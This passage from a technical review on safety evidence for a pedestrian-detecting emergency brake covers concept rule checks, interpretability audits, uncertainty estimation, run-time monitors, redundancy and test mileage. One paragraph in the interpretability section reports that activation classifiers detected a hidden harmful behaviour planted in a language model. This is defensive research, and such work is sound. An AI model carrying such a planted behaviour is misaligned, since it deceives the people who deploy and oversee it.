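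The threshold determines how such an alarm can be used. With a low threshold, the alarm caught at least 98% of EfficientDet's faulty images, and at least 60% of its alarms were right. How good this result is depends on how many images were faulty. The paper gives a share of 27.7%, but EfficientDet's scores suggest that its own share was nearer 60%. If so, an alarm that went off for every image would have done almost as well. With a high threshold, at least 95% of the alarms were right, but it caught only about a tenth of the faulty images. The high threshold seems more useful, since engineers could collect errors from unlabelled recordings without looking through many false alarms.

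Fuzzy logic helped mainly when the threshold was untuned. At the default of 0.5, it raised EfficientDet's F1 score, which combines the share of errors found with the share of alarms that were correct, from 0.41 to 0.59. With the best possible threshold for each method, the scores were nearly equal, at 0.749 and 0.755.

A second rule, that a person should have a body part, is meant to catch the opposite error, detecting a person where there is none, which could cause ghost braking. Only 1.6% of Mask R-CNN's boxes and 0.03% of EfficientDet's had this error. Because the errors were so rare, most alarms were false, and the best F1 scores were about 0.25 for Mask R-CNN and 0.12 for EfficientDet. The rule worked better for large boxes than for very small ones.

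The researchers also looked at the images with the lowest consistency. EfficientDet sometimes missed a person whose face was only slightly covered. Mask R-CNN drew boxes that were too small around people when an obstacle split their visible body into separate parts, and it seemed to confuse features of people with those of animals and puppets. These patterns may be the most practical result for a development team, because the team can use them to decide which images to add to the training data. For the pedestrian brake, the team could collect pictures of people behind railings, retrain the detector, and test whether it still makes the error.

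Both detectors had average consistency scores above 0.97 across all images. These scores are not reassuring by themselves, because most pixels show sky, road or furniture, where no body part is present and the rule is automatically true.

People choose the concepts and write the rules, so the check can find only the problems those concepts and rules cover. Schwalbe and colleagues note that assumptions about anatomy could lead to unfair safety guarantees. For instance, a rule that every person has visible legs would wrongly cast doubt on correct detections of some wheelchair users. The five body parts in the experiment also leave out the torso, so the alarm could not locate a missed torso. Adding a concept is fairly easy because it needs only a small classifier, but the team has to think of the concept first. A list based on SMIRK's three adult figures would probably not include reflective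 strips.

Concept models can be used to check more than rules about body parts. In *Concept Embedding Analysis Based Methods* (2022), Schwalbe also checks whether concepts that people consider similar have similar directions in the network, and whether a concept's representation stays the same when an irrelevant property changes. For example, a detector should represent "leg" in much the same way for tall and short people. The dissertation uses these checks in a safety argument as evidence about errors in a network's internal logic, alongside evidence on ordinary generalisation and robustness.

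### Rules in words and proofs about them

Training a concept model requires labelled images for every concept. Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024) avoided much of this work in *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models* by using CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions. CLIP converts an image or a text into a vector of 512 numbers, and the vectors for an image and a fitting caption point in similar directions. To find the direction for "metallic", the researchers averaged the vectors for captions such as "a photo of a metallic object".

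Their specification language, Con_spec, has two basic statements. One is that the classifier predicts a certain class for an image. The other is that one concept is stronger than another in that image, written with a "greater than" sign. Engineers combine these with "and", "or" and "not". A typical rule is:

predict(truck) ⇒ wheels > ears

Whenever the classifier predicts a truck, its representation of the image should be closer to "wheels" than to "ears". A rule for the pedestrian detector could be predict(pedestrian) ⇒ head > bus stop. This rule only compares how strongly the two concepts are present, so the detector could still use bus stops.

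The researchers tested ResNet18, which sorted photographs into ten classes such as truck, car and ship with 96.7% accuracy. Its activations have no direct relation to CLIP's, so they fitted a linear map between the two. They then generated 522 rules from human annotations. A concept counted as relevant to a class if people had marked it in more than 70% of that class's training images. Trucks had six relevant concepts and twelve irrelevant ones, which gave 72 rules.

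The helper model introduces its own errors. On test images of trucks, most rules held nearly every time, but rules involving "text" held much less often, even though "text" was one of the relevant concepts for trucks. The map also accounted for only about 79% of the variation in CLIP's representations. In one example, CLIP correctly recognised a plane, but ResNet18 classified it as a ship, and so did the mapped activations. Mangal and colleagues present this as evidence that the two models' representations do not match exactly. The result is also partly reassuring, because the map preserved ResNet18's error instead of replacing it with CLIP's correct answer. But when a rule fails, engineers still have to find out whether the classifier, the map, CLIP or the rule is at fault.

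The proof covers only the last layer of ResNet18, which turns 512 activations into ten class scores with a single linear calculation. A solver looked for activations that this layer would classify as a truck even though "ears" was at least as strong as "wheels". If the solver finds none in a given region, the rule holds everywhere in that region. Each search took at most a few seconds.

The difficult part was choosing the region. The researchers took a set of images, recorded the lowest and highest value of each activation, and allowed every combination in between. A toy example with two activations shows the problem. Let the first be the strength of "wheels" and the second the strength of "ears", and suppose there are two truck images:

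- Image A has the values (5, 4), so wheels are stronger.
- Image B has the values (3, 1), so wheels are stronger here too.

The region now allows 3 to 5 for wheels and 1 to 4 for ears, so it includes (3, 4), where ears are stronger. Neither image has these values, and perhaps no real truck would. A region over 512 activations contains far more such combinations.

Mangal and colleagues tried smaller regions for trucks and cars. Using only correctly classified images reduced the violations, and dividing these images into groups with similar activation patterns reduced them further. But the only regions that satisfied every rule contained a single image each. In the toy example, a region containing only image A is the point (5, 4), where the rule obviously holds. They compare their results to local robustness proofs, which cover small changes around one input. A proof that covers more would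 need a mathematical description of the set of all realistic images, which nobody yet knows how to write.

Even a proof for a large region would cover activations rather than road scenes, because it leaves out the layers that turn pixels into activations. A road worker in unfamiliar clothing could produce activations outside that region. The proof also holds only for "wheels" and "ears" as CLIP represents them. A follow-up study, *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs* (2025), replaces the proof with statistics on how often such rules hold, and uses them to locate faults and monitor a network during operation. A safety team would probably find a measured failure rate on representative images more useful than a proof about one image.

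### Searching a network by meaning

Both methods start with concepts that somebody has listed, and miss anything else the network has learned. SemanticLens starts with the network's components. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, describe how it assigns a meaning to each neuron, a single unit of the network:

1. A program finds the images that activate the neuron most strongly. About 30 are enough.
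2. It crops each image to the part that caused the activation.
3. CLIP or a similar model converts each crop into a list of numbers, and the program averages these lists.

The average places the neuron in CLIP's space of meanings, where engineers can search for it with words. A search for "watermark", for example, finds neurons that respond to text printed over pictures. Fraunhofer HHI, the German research institute where the team works, offers an online demonstration of the search.

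For an audit, engineers write one list of valid concepts and one of spurious concepts. The program compares each neuron with both lists and subtracts its similarity to an empty caption, which removes background noise. Suppose the pedestrian team lists "head" and "legs" as valid and "bus stop" as spurious, and three neurons have these invented similarities:

| Neuron | Head | Legs | Bus stop | Empty caption | Result |
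|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.20 | Valid (0.11 above the empty caption) |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.20 | Spurious (0.09 above) |
| 3 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.20 | Neither, so a person inspects it |

The program also estimates how much each neuron contributes to the output, using a method related to layer-wise relevance propagation. A neuron that responds to bus stops would be more worrying if it had a large influence on the pedestrian score than if it had none. This estimate is itself an attribution, so engineers need evidence that it is faithful.

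Dreyer and colleagues audited ResNet50v2, a widely used photograph classifier. To recognize the class "ox", the classifier used valid features such as curved horns, but also neurons that respond to palm trees, carts and Indian people, which often appear with oxen in the training pictures. The researchers then tested it on generated images that contained these features but no ox. With only one of the features, the "ox" score was easy to distinguish from that of real ox pictures. With all three, "ox" was among the classifier's top five answers for more than half of the images. Testing each feature separately could have missed this. The classifier also used spurious or background features, such as snow for shovels, in all 26 other classes they audited.

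A second test shows that finding such neurons does not necessarily solve the problem. A network for detecting skin cancer relied on plasters, rulers and reddish skin as cues. The researchers removed the 40 neurons they had linked to such cues from the 512 in its second-to-last layer. Separately, they retrained the network on images with artificial versions of the cues added at random. Both approaches slightly improved accuracy on clean images, for melanomas from 71.4% to 72.8%. But when the researchers gave harmless spots a red tint, the accuracy of the network without the 40 neurons still fell by more than 20%. Only retraining greatly reduced the effect. The remaining neurons evidently carried enough information about redness to affect the network's output, so finding no more suspicious neurons in an audit does not prove that a cue has lost its influence.

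SemanticLens also depends on neurons having a fairly clear meaning. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, and the average position of such a neuron may describe none of them. The researchers developed automatic measures of clarity, which agreed well with the judgements of more than 200 people (correlations above 0.74). Several common networks scored poorly on these measures, including vision transformers, a newer type of image network.

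Neurons that match neither list are not necessarily a fault, because a network may solve its task soundly without using human concepts. It could recognise people by a combination of outline and texture that works in every light but has no name. A rule requiring the detector to represent "head" would then reject a good detector. Barez and colleagues add that labels for a network's parts partly reflect the choices of the people who assign them, and several descriptions can fit the same behaviour. It therefore seems better to treat a missing concept as a lack of evidence, and to record a failure only when tests with altered images show an unsafe dependence. The team might still prefer a detector with recognisable concepts, since it can check more of that detector's reasoning.

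### The state of mechanistic interpretability in 2026

Mechanistic interpretability could in principle provide stronger evidence, because its goal is to trace the whole computation from input to output. But Barez and colleagues find that current methods explain only a fraction of what networks do. They also say the assumption that understanding a network makes it safer is largely untested.

Partial coverage can create false confidence. If engineers examine 30% of a detector's computation and find no reliance on bus stops, the detector may still rely on them in the other 70%. Barez and colleagues therefore want every report to state how much of the computation it covered. An assessor can evaluate the claim "We found no bus-stop neuron among the 200 most influential neurons in layer 4", but that finding is not enough to show that the detector does not use bus stops.

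Careful explanations of how a network works can also turn out to be incomplete. In 2023, researchers published an explanation of how small networks learn certain algebraic operations. A second team argued in 2024 that it was incomplete and proposed another, and in 2025 a third team showed that both were incomplete. These networks were tiny compared with a pedestrian detector, and their tasks had exact mathematical definitions.

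Most of the recent research is on language models. Early work on circuits, the groups of connected components that perform a task, studied convolutional networks, the type found in many camera systems. But few large studies have examined modern versions of these networks. Some newer techniques analyse a simpler substitute that imitates the original network's activations. As with SAFEXPLAIN's surrogate model, the substitute may work differently from the original, so finding no harmful mechanism in it does not show that the original has none.

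The methods have had clearer success at detection. Barez and colleagues describe simple classifiers applied to the activations of a language model with a hidden harmful behaviour. The classifiers separated inputs that triggered the behaviour from ordinary ones with a score above 0.99, where 1 is perfect. Like the body-part alarm, they only had to find a signal, not explain it. However, researchers had planted the behaviour, and it left an unusually clear trace.

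*Position* (2026), a paper on evidence for AI governance, argues that observing behaviour alone cannot verify some of the safety claims that regulators now want. It proposes adding internal evidence, such as a comparison of a network's components before and after safety training. It also calls a safety claim fragile if an independent party cannot reproduce the check, or if the claim is broader than the evidence supports. Concept checks can be fragile in both ways. To make its checks reproducible, the pedestrian team would have to keep the concept labels, the choice of layer, the helper model's version and the alarm thresholds, and give them to the assessor with the detector.

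As with explanations, the team has to repeat these checks after every update. An old concept model that no longer reads the right concept would still produce values between 0 and 1 without any error message, and the alarm might stop going off. As a precaution, the team can keep images in which the detector is known to miss people with visible heads, and replay the recorded "head" and "person" values to test the alarm's arithmetic. After an update, the team also has to measure the concept models again on labelled images and find new examples of missed people, since the update may have corrected the old errors.

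## Measuring a model's uncertainty about single predictions

Most checks of explanations and concepts take place before release. While the car is moving, it also needs a warning when the detector's output for the current image is unreliable. The confidence score alone is a poor warning because it can be the same for aleatoric uncertainty about a grey shape in fog and epistemic uncertainty about a clearly visible child unlike anyone in the training images. To tell the two apart, engineers compute several plausible predictions for the same image and measure how much the predictions disagree.

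### Obtaining several predictions

A deep ensemble is a group of networks that engineers train separately, usually with the same design and images but different random starting weights. The networks should make similar predictions about adults, who appear many times in the training images. Their predictions about a child may differ, because nothing in training forced them to match. An ensemble of five networks takes about five times as much computation to train and run as a single network.

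Monte Carlo dropout needs only one network. Dropout switches off a random selection of the network's units at each training step so that the network does not depend too heavily on any of them. Engineers normally disable it after training, but if they leave it on, the network gives a slightly different prediction each time it processes the same image. Training takes no longer than usual, but the repeated runs slow down each prediction. Twenty runs of 10 milliseconds each take 0.2 seconds, twice the limit in the plan for the pedestrian detector.

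A Bayesian neural network has a range of plausible values for each weight, such as 0.8 give or take 0.1, instead of a single number. A program repeatedly draws a complete set of weights at random and makes a prediction with each set. Nobody can calculate these ranges exactly for a large network, so engineers use approximations, such as the Laplace approximation that Schwalbe and colleagues used for their concept models.

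### Splitting the uncertainty in two

Entropy expresses the uncertainty of a prediction in bits. If p is the probability that an object is a pedestrian, the entropy is:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

It is 0 when p is 0 or 1, and reaches its maximum of 1 bit at p = 0.5. With several predictions for the same object, engineers can split the total:

H(average prediction) = average of H(each prediction) + mutual information

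The left side is the total uncertainty. The average entropy of the individual predictions is the aleatoric part, and the mutual information is the epistemic part, which measures how much a person would learn about the answer, on average, by finding out which network is right. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) describes this split as standard for detecting out-of-distribution inputs and for active learning, in which a program chooses which images people should label next.

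The following table applies the formula to four networks:

| Probability of "pedestrian" from each network | Total (bits) | Aleatoric part | Epistemic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.02, 0.02, 0.02, 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0 |

The average probability is 0.5 in the first two rows, so the total uncertainty is 1 bit in both. In the first row, each network is fairly confident, with an entropy of 0.47 bits, and the remaining 0.53 bits come from disagreement between the networks. In the second row, all four networks rate the image as ambiguous, each giving a probability of 0.5.

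The third row could describe four networks that all misclassify a child as a post. The formula measures disagreement between networks, so it would not detect this shared error.

Mutual information also depends on where the predictions lie, not only on how far apart they are. Two networks that give 0.6 and 0.4 have a mutual information of 0.03 bits, while two that give 0.99 and 0.79 have 0.09 bits, although the predictions are 0.2 apart in both cases. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) lists this among several properties that researchers consider undesirable, and instead uses the variance of the predictions, which is 0.01 for both pairs. For the four networks in the first row of the table, the variance method attributes 64% of the total uncertainty to epistemic uncertainty, compared with 53% for entropy, so an alarm threshold is meaningful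 only for the formula it was set for.

### Verifying the estimate

An uncertainty estimate is itself an output of the system, so engineers have to verify it. People can't label an image with its correct uncertainty, so most tests have to compare many estimates with the errors that occurred. *Tailored Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Learning Systems* (Sicking, Akila and colleagues, 2022) proposes five steps. Engineers collect the requirements on the estimate, turn them into measurable acceptance criteria, choose a method, and then test it in two stages, including a search for systematic weaknesses. One requirement the paper gives as an example is that a medical system should not mark up a scan unless it is 99.5% certain.

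In a well-calibrated detector, about 90% of detections with a score of about 0.9 are right. Suppose a detector gets 820 of 1,000 such detections right, and 290 of 500 with a score of about 0.6. The gaps between score and accuracy are 0.08 and 0.02. The expected calibration error is the average of these gaps weighted by the number of detections, which is 0.06 here. But an average can hide a few extreme failures, such as when the detector labels road workers as traffic signs with a score of 0.99. Sicking and colleagues therefore also suggest measures that focus on the worst cases. For a distance estimate, engineers can divide each error by the stated uncertainty. If the detector places a pedestrian at 30 metres with an uncertainty of 0.5 metres, and the true distance is 32 metres, the result is 4. The team should look closely at such cases even if they are rare.

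**Out-of-distribution inputs.** The uncertainty estimate should be higher for unfamiliar images than for familiar ones. Researchers usually report the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar image receives a higher estimate than a randomly chosen familiar one. *probly* (2026) ran this test on networks trained on ImageNet, using images only slightly unlike ImageNet as well as very different ones, such as pictures of textures. Evidential models were among the worst performers. They would otherwise be attractive for a car because they estimate their uncertainty in a single run.

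Calibration can deteriorate when conditions change, so good calibration on dry days does not guarantee good calibration in rain. The team needs a separate calibration result for every important condition in the operational design domain. It also has to check whether the uncertainty estimate rises when the detector makes errors more often.

Epistemic uncertainty should fall when the team adds relevant data. Suppose a model trained only on adults has an average mutual information of 0.30 bits on images of children, and this falls to 0.08 bits once the team adds 1,000 images of children. That is encouraging, but the team should also train a second version with 1,000 more images of adults instead. If the value for children falls to 0.10 bits in that version, the estimate depends on the amount of data rather than their relevance. Aleatoric uncertainty about a pedestrian half hidden by fog should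 remain high in both versions.

The comparison with extra adults addresses an objection in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025). As the amount of familiar training data grows, the range of plausible weights narrows, and epistemic uncertainty becomes less useful for detecting unfamiliar inputs. The paper argues that even a perfect estimate of this uncertainty would not solve the problem, because it would measure uncertainty about which label to choose, while the engineers want to know whether the image resembles the training data.

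### Networks that agree too much

Several recent papers report a more basic failure, epistemic collapse, in which the epistemic part is far too small. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) examined ensembles of networks that process connected data, such as links between measuring stations. The networks had different starting weights but converged to very similar predictions, even on shifted data, where their errors grew. *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation* (2026) studied networks that label every pixel and found that the epistemic part was much smaller than the aleatoric part for nearly all of them.

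Part of the cause is that a small ensemble cannot produce certain combinations of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, as *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (Christensen, Hannemose et al., 2026) shows. For example, if four networks predict 0.95 on average, they disagree most when three give 1 and the other gives 0.8. The aleatoric part is then 0.18 bits and the epistemic part 0.11. With twenty networks, nineteen could give 1 and the other 0, and all 0.29 bits would be epistemic. Larger ensembles therefore reduce the problem, but a car's computer may not be able to run twenty detectors.

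*Position: Predictive Uncertainty Is Not Enough* (2026) derives limits of the same kind. The mutual information of four networks, which measures their disagreement, cannot exceed 2 bits, while the total uncertainty about 1,000 possible classes can reach almost 10 bits. The paper concludes that, because of this ceiling, disagreement cannot reliably distinguish familiar from unfamiliar inputs even when the difference is large. It recommends also estimating how probable the input is, on a graded scale without a fixed boundary between in-distribution and out-of-distribution.

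The split is less informative when the two parts rise and fall together, as they can. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) cites a large benchmark in which their rank correlation was at least 0.88 on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. The researchers who ran the benchmark concluded that current methods fail to separate the two parts, although others dispute this. A high correlation does not prove that the methods fail, since unfamiliar images may also be harder to interpret. But in another comparison in the paper, the correlation was 0.985 for a pretrained network and 0.312 for one trained from scratch, so the split may be less informative for developers who start from a network pretrained on other photographs.

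Some studies also report good results. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) compared three versions of epistemic uncertainty on networks trained on CIFAR-10 and found that mutual information separated familiar from unfamiliar images most reliably, though it notes that this ranking may depend on the kind of shift. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) supports mutual information on practical grounds but acknowledges that it has drawbacks and that there is often no clear boundary between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. In the segmentation study, ensembles suffered less from epistemic collapse than other methods and were best at detecting unfamiliar inputs.

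The clearest success comes from nuclear fusion. *Physics Attention Transformer Surrogate for Rapid Vertical Instability Growth Rate Prediction* (2026) used five networks to predict how quickly the hot gas in a reactor becomes unstable. The networks disagreed more on cases further from the training data (a rank correlation of 0.73). The average error was 3.1 per second in the quarter of cases where they disagreed least and 18.3 per second in the quarter where they disagreed most.

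The pedestrian team can therefore use disagreement between networks as a warning if it has tested this uncertainty estimate on its own detector. Low disagreement is weaker evidence that a prediction is reliable, because networks trained on the same images can have the same gaps in what they learned.

### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers instead of a single one, and guarantees how often the set contains the truth. It works with any model. Suppose the car has to classify an object ahead as a pedestrian, a cyclist or a post, and the team wants the right answer in the set at least 95% of the time:

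1. The team collects 999 labelled images that it did not use in training.
2. For each image, it calculates 1 minus the probability that the network gave to the right answer. A high value means that the network did badly.
3. It sorts these values and takes the 950th smallest, because 950 is 95% of 999 + 1. Suppose this value is 0.8.
4. For a new image, the set contains every answer with a probability of at least 1 − 0.8 = 0.2.

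If the network gives 0.55 to "pedestrian", 0.30 to "cyclist" and 0.15 to "post", the prediction set is "pedestrian or cyclist". As a precaution, the car could brake whenever the set includes "pedestrian", but it would then also brake more often when nothing is in its way.

The guarantee holds even if the network's probabilities are inaccurate, although a poor network produces larger sets. But it requires the new images to come from the same source as the 999, and it holds only on average. If 5% of the pedestrians are children, the sets could contain the right answer for 98% of adults and only 38% of children and still reach 95% overall. The team can repeat the procedure for children alone, but *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* points out that the result becomes uninformative when there are few images. It also notes that engineers can reweight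 the data to allow for a change in conditions if they know how much more or less common each kind of input has become, which they cannot know for clothing they never thought of.

The method also does not separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty, because a large prediction set can result from fog or from an unfamiliar object. If the detector draws no box around a person, the method has no object to classify.

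### Moving a threshold to another distance or into rain

In the same October 2026 study, Milin Patel and Rolf Jung of Kempten University of Applied Sciences tested what happens to such a guarantee under a triggering condition, as defined in ISO 21448. They trained four networks to detect cars in lidar data on each of two public datasets, KITTI and nuScenes, and counted a detection only if at least three of the four networks drew overlapping boxes.

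They then calculated two uncertainty values for each detection. The spatial value rises as the networks' boxes overlap less. The existence value is 1 minus the networks' average confidence, counting a network that drew no box as 0. For instance, if three networks each have a confidence of 0.9 and the fourth finds nothing, the existence value is 1 − 2.7/4 = 0.325. The system rejects a detection if the chosen value is above a threshold.

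The main target was for at most 1% of accepted detections to be wrong, averaged over single lidar frames. The researchers selected the threshold with a statistical method called Learn then Test, which allowed a 5% chance of missing this target on data like those used in the selection. They then applied the threshold unchanged to different data, moving it between near and far objects, between clear weather and rain, and between the two collections, each with its own detector.

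With every frame treated as independent evidence, some thresholds clearly failed. The spatial threshold from nuScenes exceeded the 1% limit on KITTI in all five random splits of the data. After a change of distance, the limit was exceeded in some splits. Rain caused no demonstrable failure at the 1% limit, but it did at a looser 10% limit included for comparison.

After a move, the thresholds that met the 1% limit accepted at most 29% of the correct detections, so the planning software would have missed more than two thirds of the cars that the networks had correctly found. Because a threshold can meet the limit by accepting almost nothing, the researchers call for a second target on missed objects. For the pedestrian brake, the first target would limit ghost braking, and the second would limit how many people the car fails to brake for.

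The rain result also shows that the usual test of an uncertainty estimate, which scores how well it separates right from wrong detections, can miss a rise in accepted errors. The existence value scored slightly better in rain (0.856) than in clear weather (0.844). Yet with the threshold chosen for the 10% limit, the average share of wrong detections among the accepted ones rose from 9% in clear weather to 17% in rain. Wrong detections were more common in rain to begin with, and they were distributed differently over the frames.

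However, frames from one recording are not independent. In nuScenes, they are half a second apart and show mostly the same cars. Counting whole recordings instead left only 5 of 240 comparisons with a definite result, all of them favourable and at the 10% limit. The study therefore does not establish that the thresholds fail in rain or at a distance. It is stronger evidence that these collections are too small to answer the question at the 1% limit, because the test alone would need at least 368 independent recordings for each condition, and the nuScenes validation set has 150. The detectors were also far from finished products, finding only about 40% of the labelled cars in nuScenes.

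### Including what engineers know about hazards

Ensemble disagreement leaves out much of what engineers know, for example that rain makes a model more likely to miss pedestrians. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) proposes combining the disagreement with this knowledge, and uses the example of a self-parking car that must not hit pedestrians.

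The method starts with a hazard analysis. A fault tree then traces a hazard, such as a collision with a hidden pedestrian, back to its possible causes, and each cause to measurable conditions such as light, rain and speed. The engineers convert the tree into a Bayesian network, a graph in which each node has a table of probabilities that depend on the nodes leading to it. One node holds the detector's uncertainty, estimated with Monte Carlo dropout, and others describe the training data and the tests. While the car is moving, it enters the current conditions into the network and calculates how likely the detector is to work correctly.

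Suppose that, in the tables, a detection with low disagreement is right 98% of the time in dry weather and 90% of the time in rain. If the rain sensor indicates a 70% chance of rain, the combined confidence is 0.7 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.98, or about 92%. Dropout alone would not adjust the confidence for the weather.

The confidence is only as accurate as the tables, whose initial values come from experts, though engineers can refine them with data from operation or simulation. The measure of data coverage is also crude. It divides the number of relevant scenes by the size of the dataset, so near-duplicates would raise it. Some of the printed rules for the operational design domain, which a program learned from simulations, contradict each other. In certain light, they place a car at 60 km/h in dry weather both inside and outside the domain. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance demonstrated the system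 in the CARLA simulator, but they report no comparison between its confidence values and the detector's actual errors. The proposal therefore organises known causes, but its confidence values still need the calibration tests described above.

### Three questions while the car is driving

A run-time monitor checks each input or output and starts a fallback if it finds a problem. *Towards Structured Evaluation of Deep Neural Network Supervisors* (2019) proposes a monitor that recognises unfamiliar inputs and hands control to a "safe track", a simpler function without machine learning that engineers can certify by conventional methods. *Fail-Safe Execution of Deep Learning based Systems through Uncertainty Monitoring* (2021) gives the example of a self-driving car that ignores an uncertain prediction and stops at the side of the street.

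SAFEXPLAIN's three reasons for distrusting a prediction are an unfamiliar input, an untrustworthy model and insufficient information. *Standardizing the Probabilistic Sources of Uncertainty* (Brando, Serra and colleagues, 2023) derives them from probability theory. It divides the probability of a new image and its answer into three factors, one for the image, one for the choice of model, and one for the answer given the image and the model. The paper calls uncertainty about the image "domain uncertainty" and uses "epistemic" only for uncertainty about the choice of model, which is narrower than the usual meaning.

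In their simplest example, several models made similar predictions in a region of a graph with very few data points, because the curve on either side had an obvious continuation. Models can therefore agree even where data is scarce, which is why the question about the image needs its own check.

Each reason points to a different weakness. According to Brando and colleagues, mainly domain uncertainty suggests that the data have changed since training. Mainly epistemic uncertainty suggests an unsuitable or biased type of model, and mainly aleatoric uncertainty suggests that the input lacks something important. The following responses for the pedestrian brake are one way to act on these findings:

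| Question | Example | Fallback in the car | Later correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the input unfamiliar? | A dog, or a person in reflective strips | Stop relying on the detector; slow down and brake for any solid obstacle on the radar | Add the case to the hazard analysis and collect data |
| Is the model untrustworthy here? | A child whom four networks classify differently | Use another model that has passed tests on such cases, or slow down if there is none | Retrain or change the model |
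| Is there too little information? | A person almost hidden behind another | Slow down for a clearer view and use another sensor | Improve the sensor or lower the permitted speed |

The fallback has to be safe too. SMIRK, the demonstrator brake, can respond to an unfamiliar image by not braking, since the driver remains in control. That is reasonable if the image would cause ghost braking, but dangerous if it shows a person. Braking hard at every alarm would be no better if another car were close behind.

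*Safety-Relevant AI-Based System Robustification with Neural Network Ensembles*, by Aldomà, Brando and colleagues, tests a system that can decline to answer. The system sorts German road signs into 43 classes using three networks in sequence. Before each network, a separate classifier estimates how likely that network is to be right. If the estimate is 0.9 or less, the image goes to the next stage. If all three estimates are 0.9 or less, the system falls back on an outside safety measure, such as slowing down or switching on the lights.

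| | Right | Wrong | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| First network alone | 62.5% | 37.5% | 0% |
| Three networks with rejection | 64.1% | 7.9% | 28.0% |

Most of the improvement comes from rejection. Of the 3,533 images that the system rejected, the first network would have misclassified 2,596 and classified 937 correctly. The system still misclassified 11% of the images it accepted. The networks were small and inaccurate, so the experiment illustrates the principle better than it predicts the performance of a real car. The 28% rejection rate would also make a car hard to sell, because the car would have to slow down for every rejected sign.

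### Redundant models and independent checkers

Safety engineers have long used redundancy, in which two or three components do the same job and the system compares their results. Conventional redundant computers should agree in every bit, but requiring this does not work well for camera-based detection, where two slightly different boxes can both be right. *Software-Only Semantic Diverse Redundancy for High-Integrity AI-Based Functionalities*, a paper from SAFEXPLAIN, therefore compares the meaning of the results, for example whether both have a confidence above a given threshold. The tool in BSC's *Safexplain DIVRED* changes the input slightly, perhaps by adding random noise, and runs the detection again.

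Comparing a detector's output on an image with its output on a noisy copy can reveal random hardware faults and detections that vanish after a tiny change. It is less likely to reveal an error the detector makes consistently. For example, a detector that has never learned to recognise children will probably miss a child in both images.

Using different networks helps only to the extent that they fail on different inputs. The University of York's *Mitigating potential deviations* calls the correlation between failures the key factor, and cites the North American blackout of 2003, in which backup systems failed in the same way as the primary ones. Suppose two detectors each miss 5% of pedestrians, and the car brakes if either finds one. If their errors were independent, both would miss only 0.25% of pedestrians. But if children account for 3 of those 5 percentage points and both detectors miss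 the same children, the car misses at least 3%. Different training data and a different kind of sensor are therefore likely to help more than retraining the same network from another random starting point. Braking when either detector finds a pedestrian also causes more unnecessary braking, because one false detection is enough to trigger it.

An independent checker avoids relying on a second network. CLEARSY's *How can Artificial Intelligence and railway safety be reconciled?* (2026) proposes one for deciding how far the track ahead of a train is free. Henon (2025), in *New Methods for Safety Demonstrations*, describes the steps:

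1. A neural network looks for the track in the image from one camera and proposes a path.
2. The checker, which uses no machine learning, looks for rails along this path in the image from a second camera.
3. It verifies that the rails are parallel and 1,435 mm apart, with plausible curves and slopes.
4. It calculates the distance to the end of the verified path. If no path passes, the free distance is zero.

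The network was a U-Net, a type commonly used to mark regions in images. Its developers trained it on 650 images from a train simulator, and its accuracy was only about 90%. According to CLEARSY, safety depends solely on the checker, so nobody needs to justify how the network works. If the network produces a wrong path, that path should fail the geometric test, and the train would stop unnecessarily.

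This argument is strong because the safety claim does not depend on the network, which people cannot read. Engineers can check the geometry formulas, the program and the computer by conventional methods. They still have to justify the rule itself, which assumes that only a free track can look like two parallel lines 1,435 mm apart. A low object between the rails might leave both rails visible, and the rule would then accept an obstructed track even if it were programmed correctly. The uncertainty in the safety claim has moved from the network to an assumption that people can read and test. Henon describes the system as a proof of concept and says the method works best when an answer is easier to verify than to find.

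The railway method suits pedestrian detection less well, because a checker can examine the boxes a detector draws but not the pedestrians it misses. Checking the boxes reduces ghost braking, as when SMIRK rejects detections that place a pedestrian in mid-air. To use the railway method, the team would have to reverse the task, so that the network proposes a stretch of free road and a checker with radar or lidar confirms that no solid object is there. As with Burton and Herd's suggestion to detect every obstacle, ghost braking could increase, and the team would still have to show that the sensor reliably detects a small child.

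## What tests and formal proofs show about failure rates

Run-time monitors check one image at a time. A carmaker also needs to know how often the whole braking system will fail, such as the average distance a car drives between cases of ghost braking. Engineers mostly estimate such rates from tests. Proofs about the network can add to this evidence, but they cover much less than one might expect.

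### How far to drive without a failure

Suppose the brake fails on average once every m kilometres. If failures are independent and equally likely on every kilometre, the chance of driving d kilometres without one is e^(−d/m). The team wants a test that a brake this bad, or worse, would pass at most 5% of the time:

e^(−d/m) ≤ 0.05, so d ≥ m × ln 20 ≈ 3m

*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) derives this rule from an ISO 21448 example about ghost braking, in which an emergency brake must not brake without cause more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. The limit therefore comes from traffic statistics. For a German figure of one collision every 3.85 million km, the rule requires about 11.5 million km of test driving, close to the 11.6 million in the literature. A hundred test cars, each driving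 50,000 km a year, would need more than two years to cover that distance.

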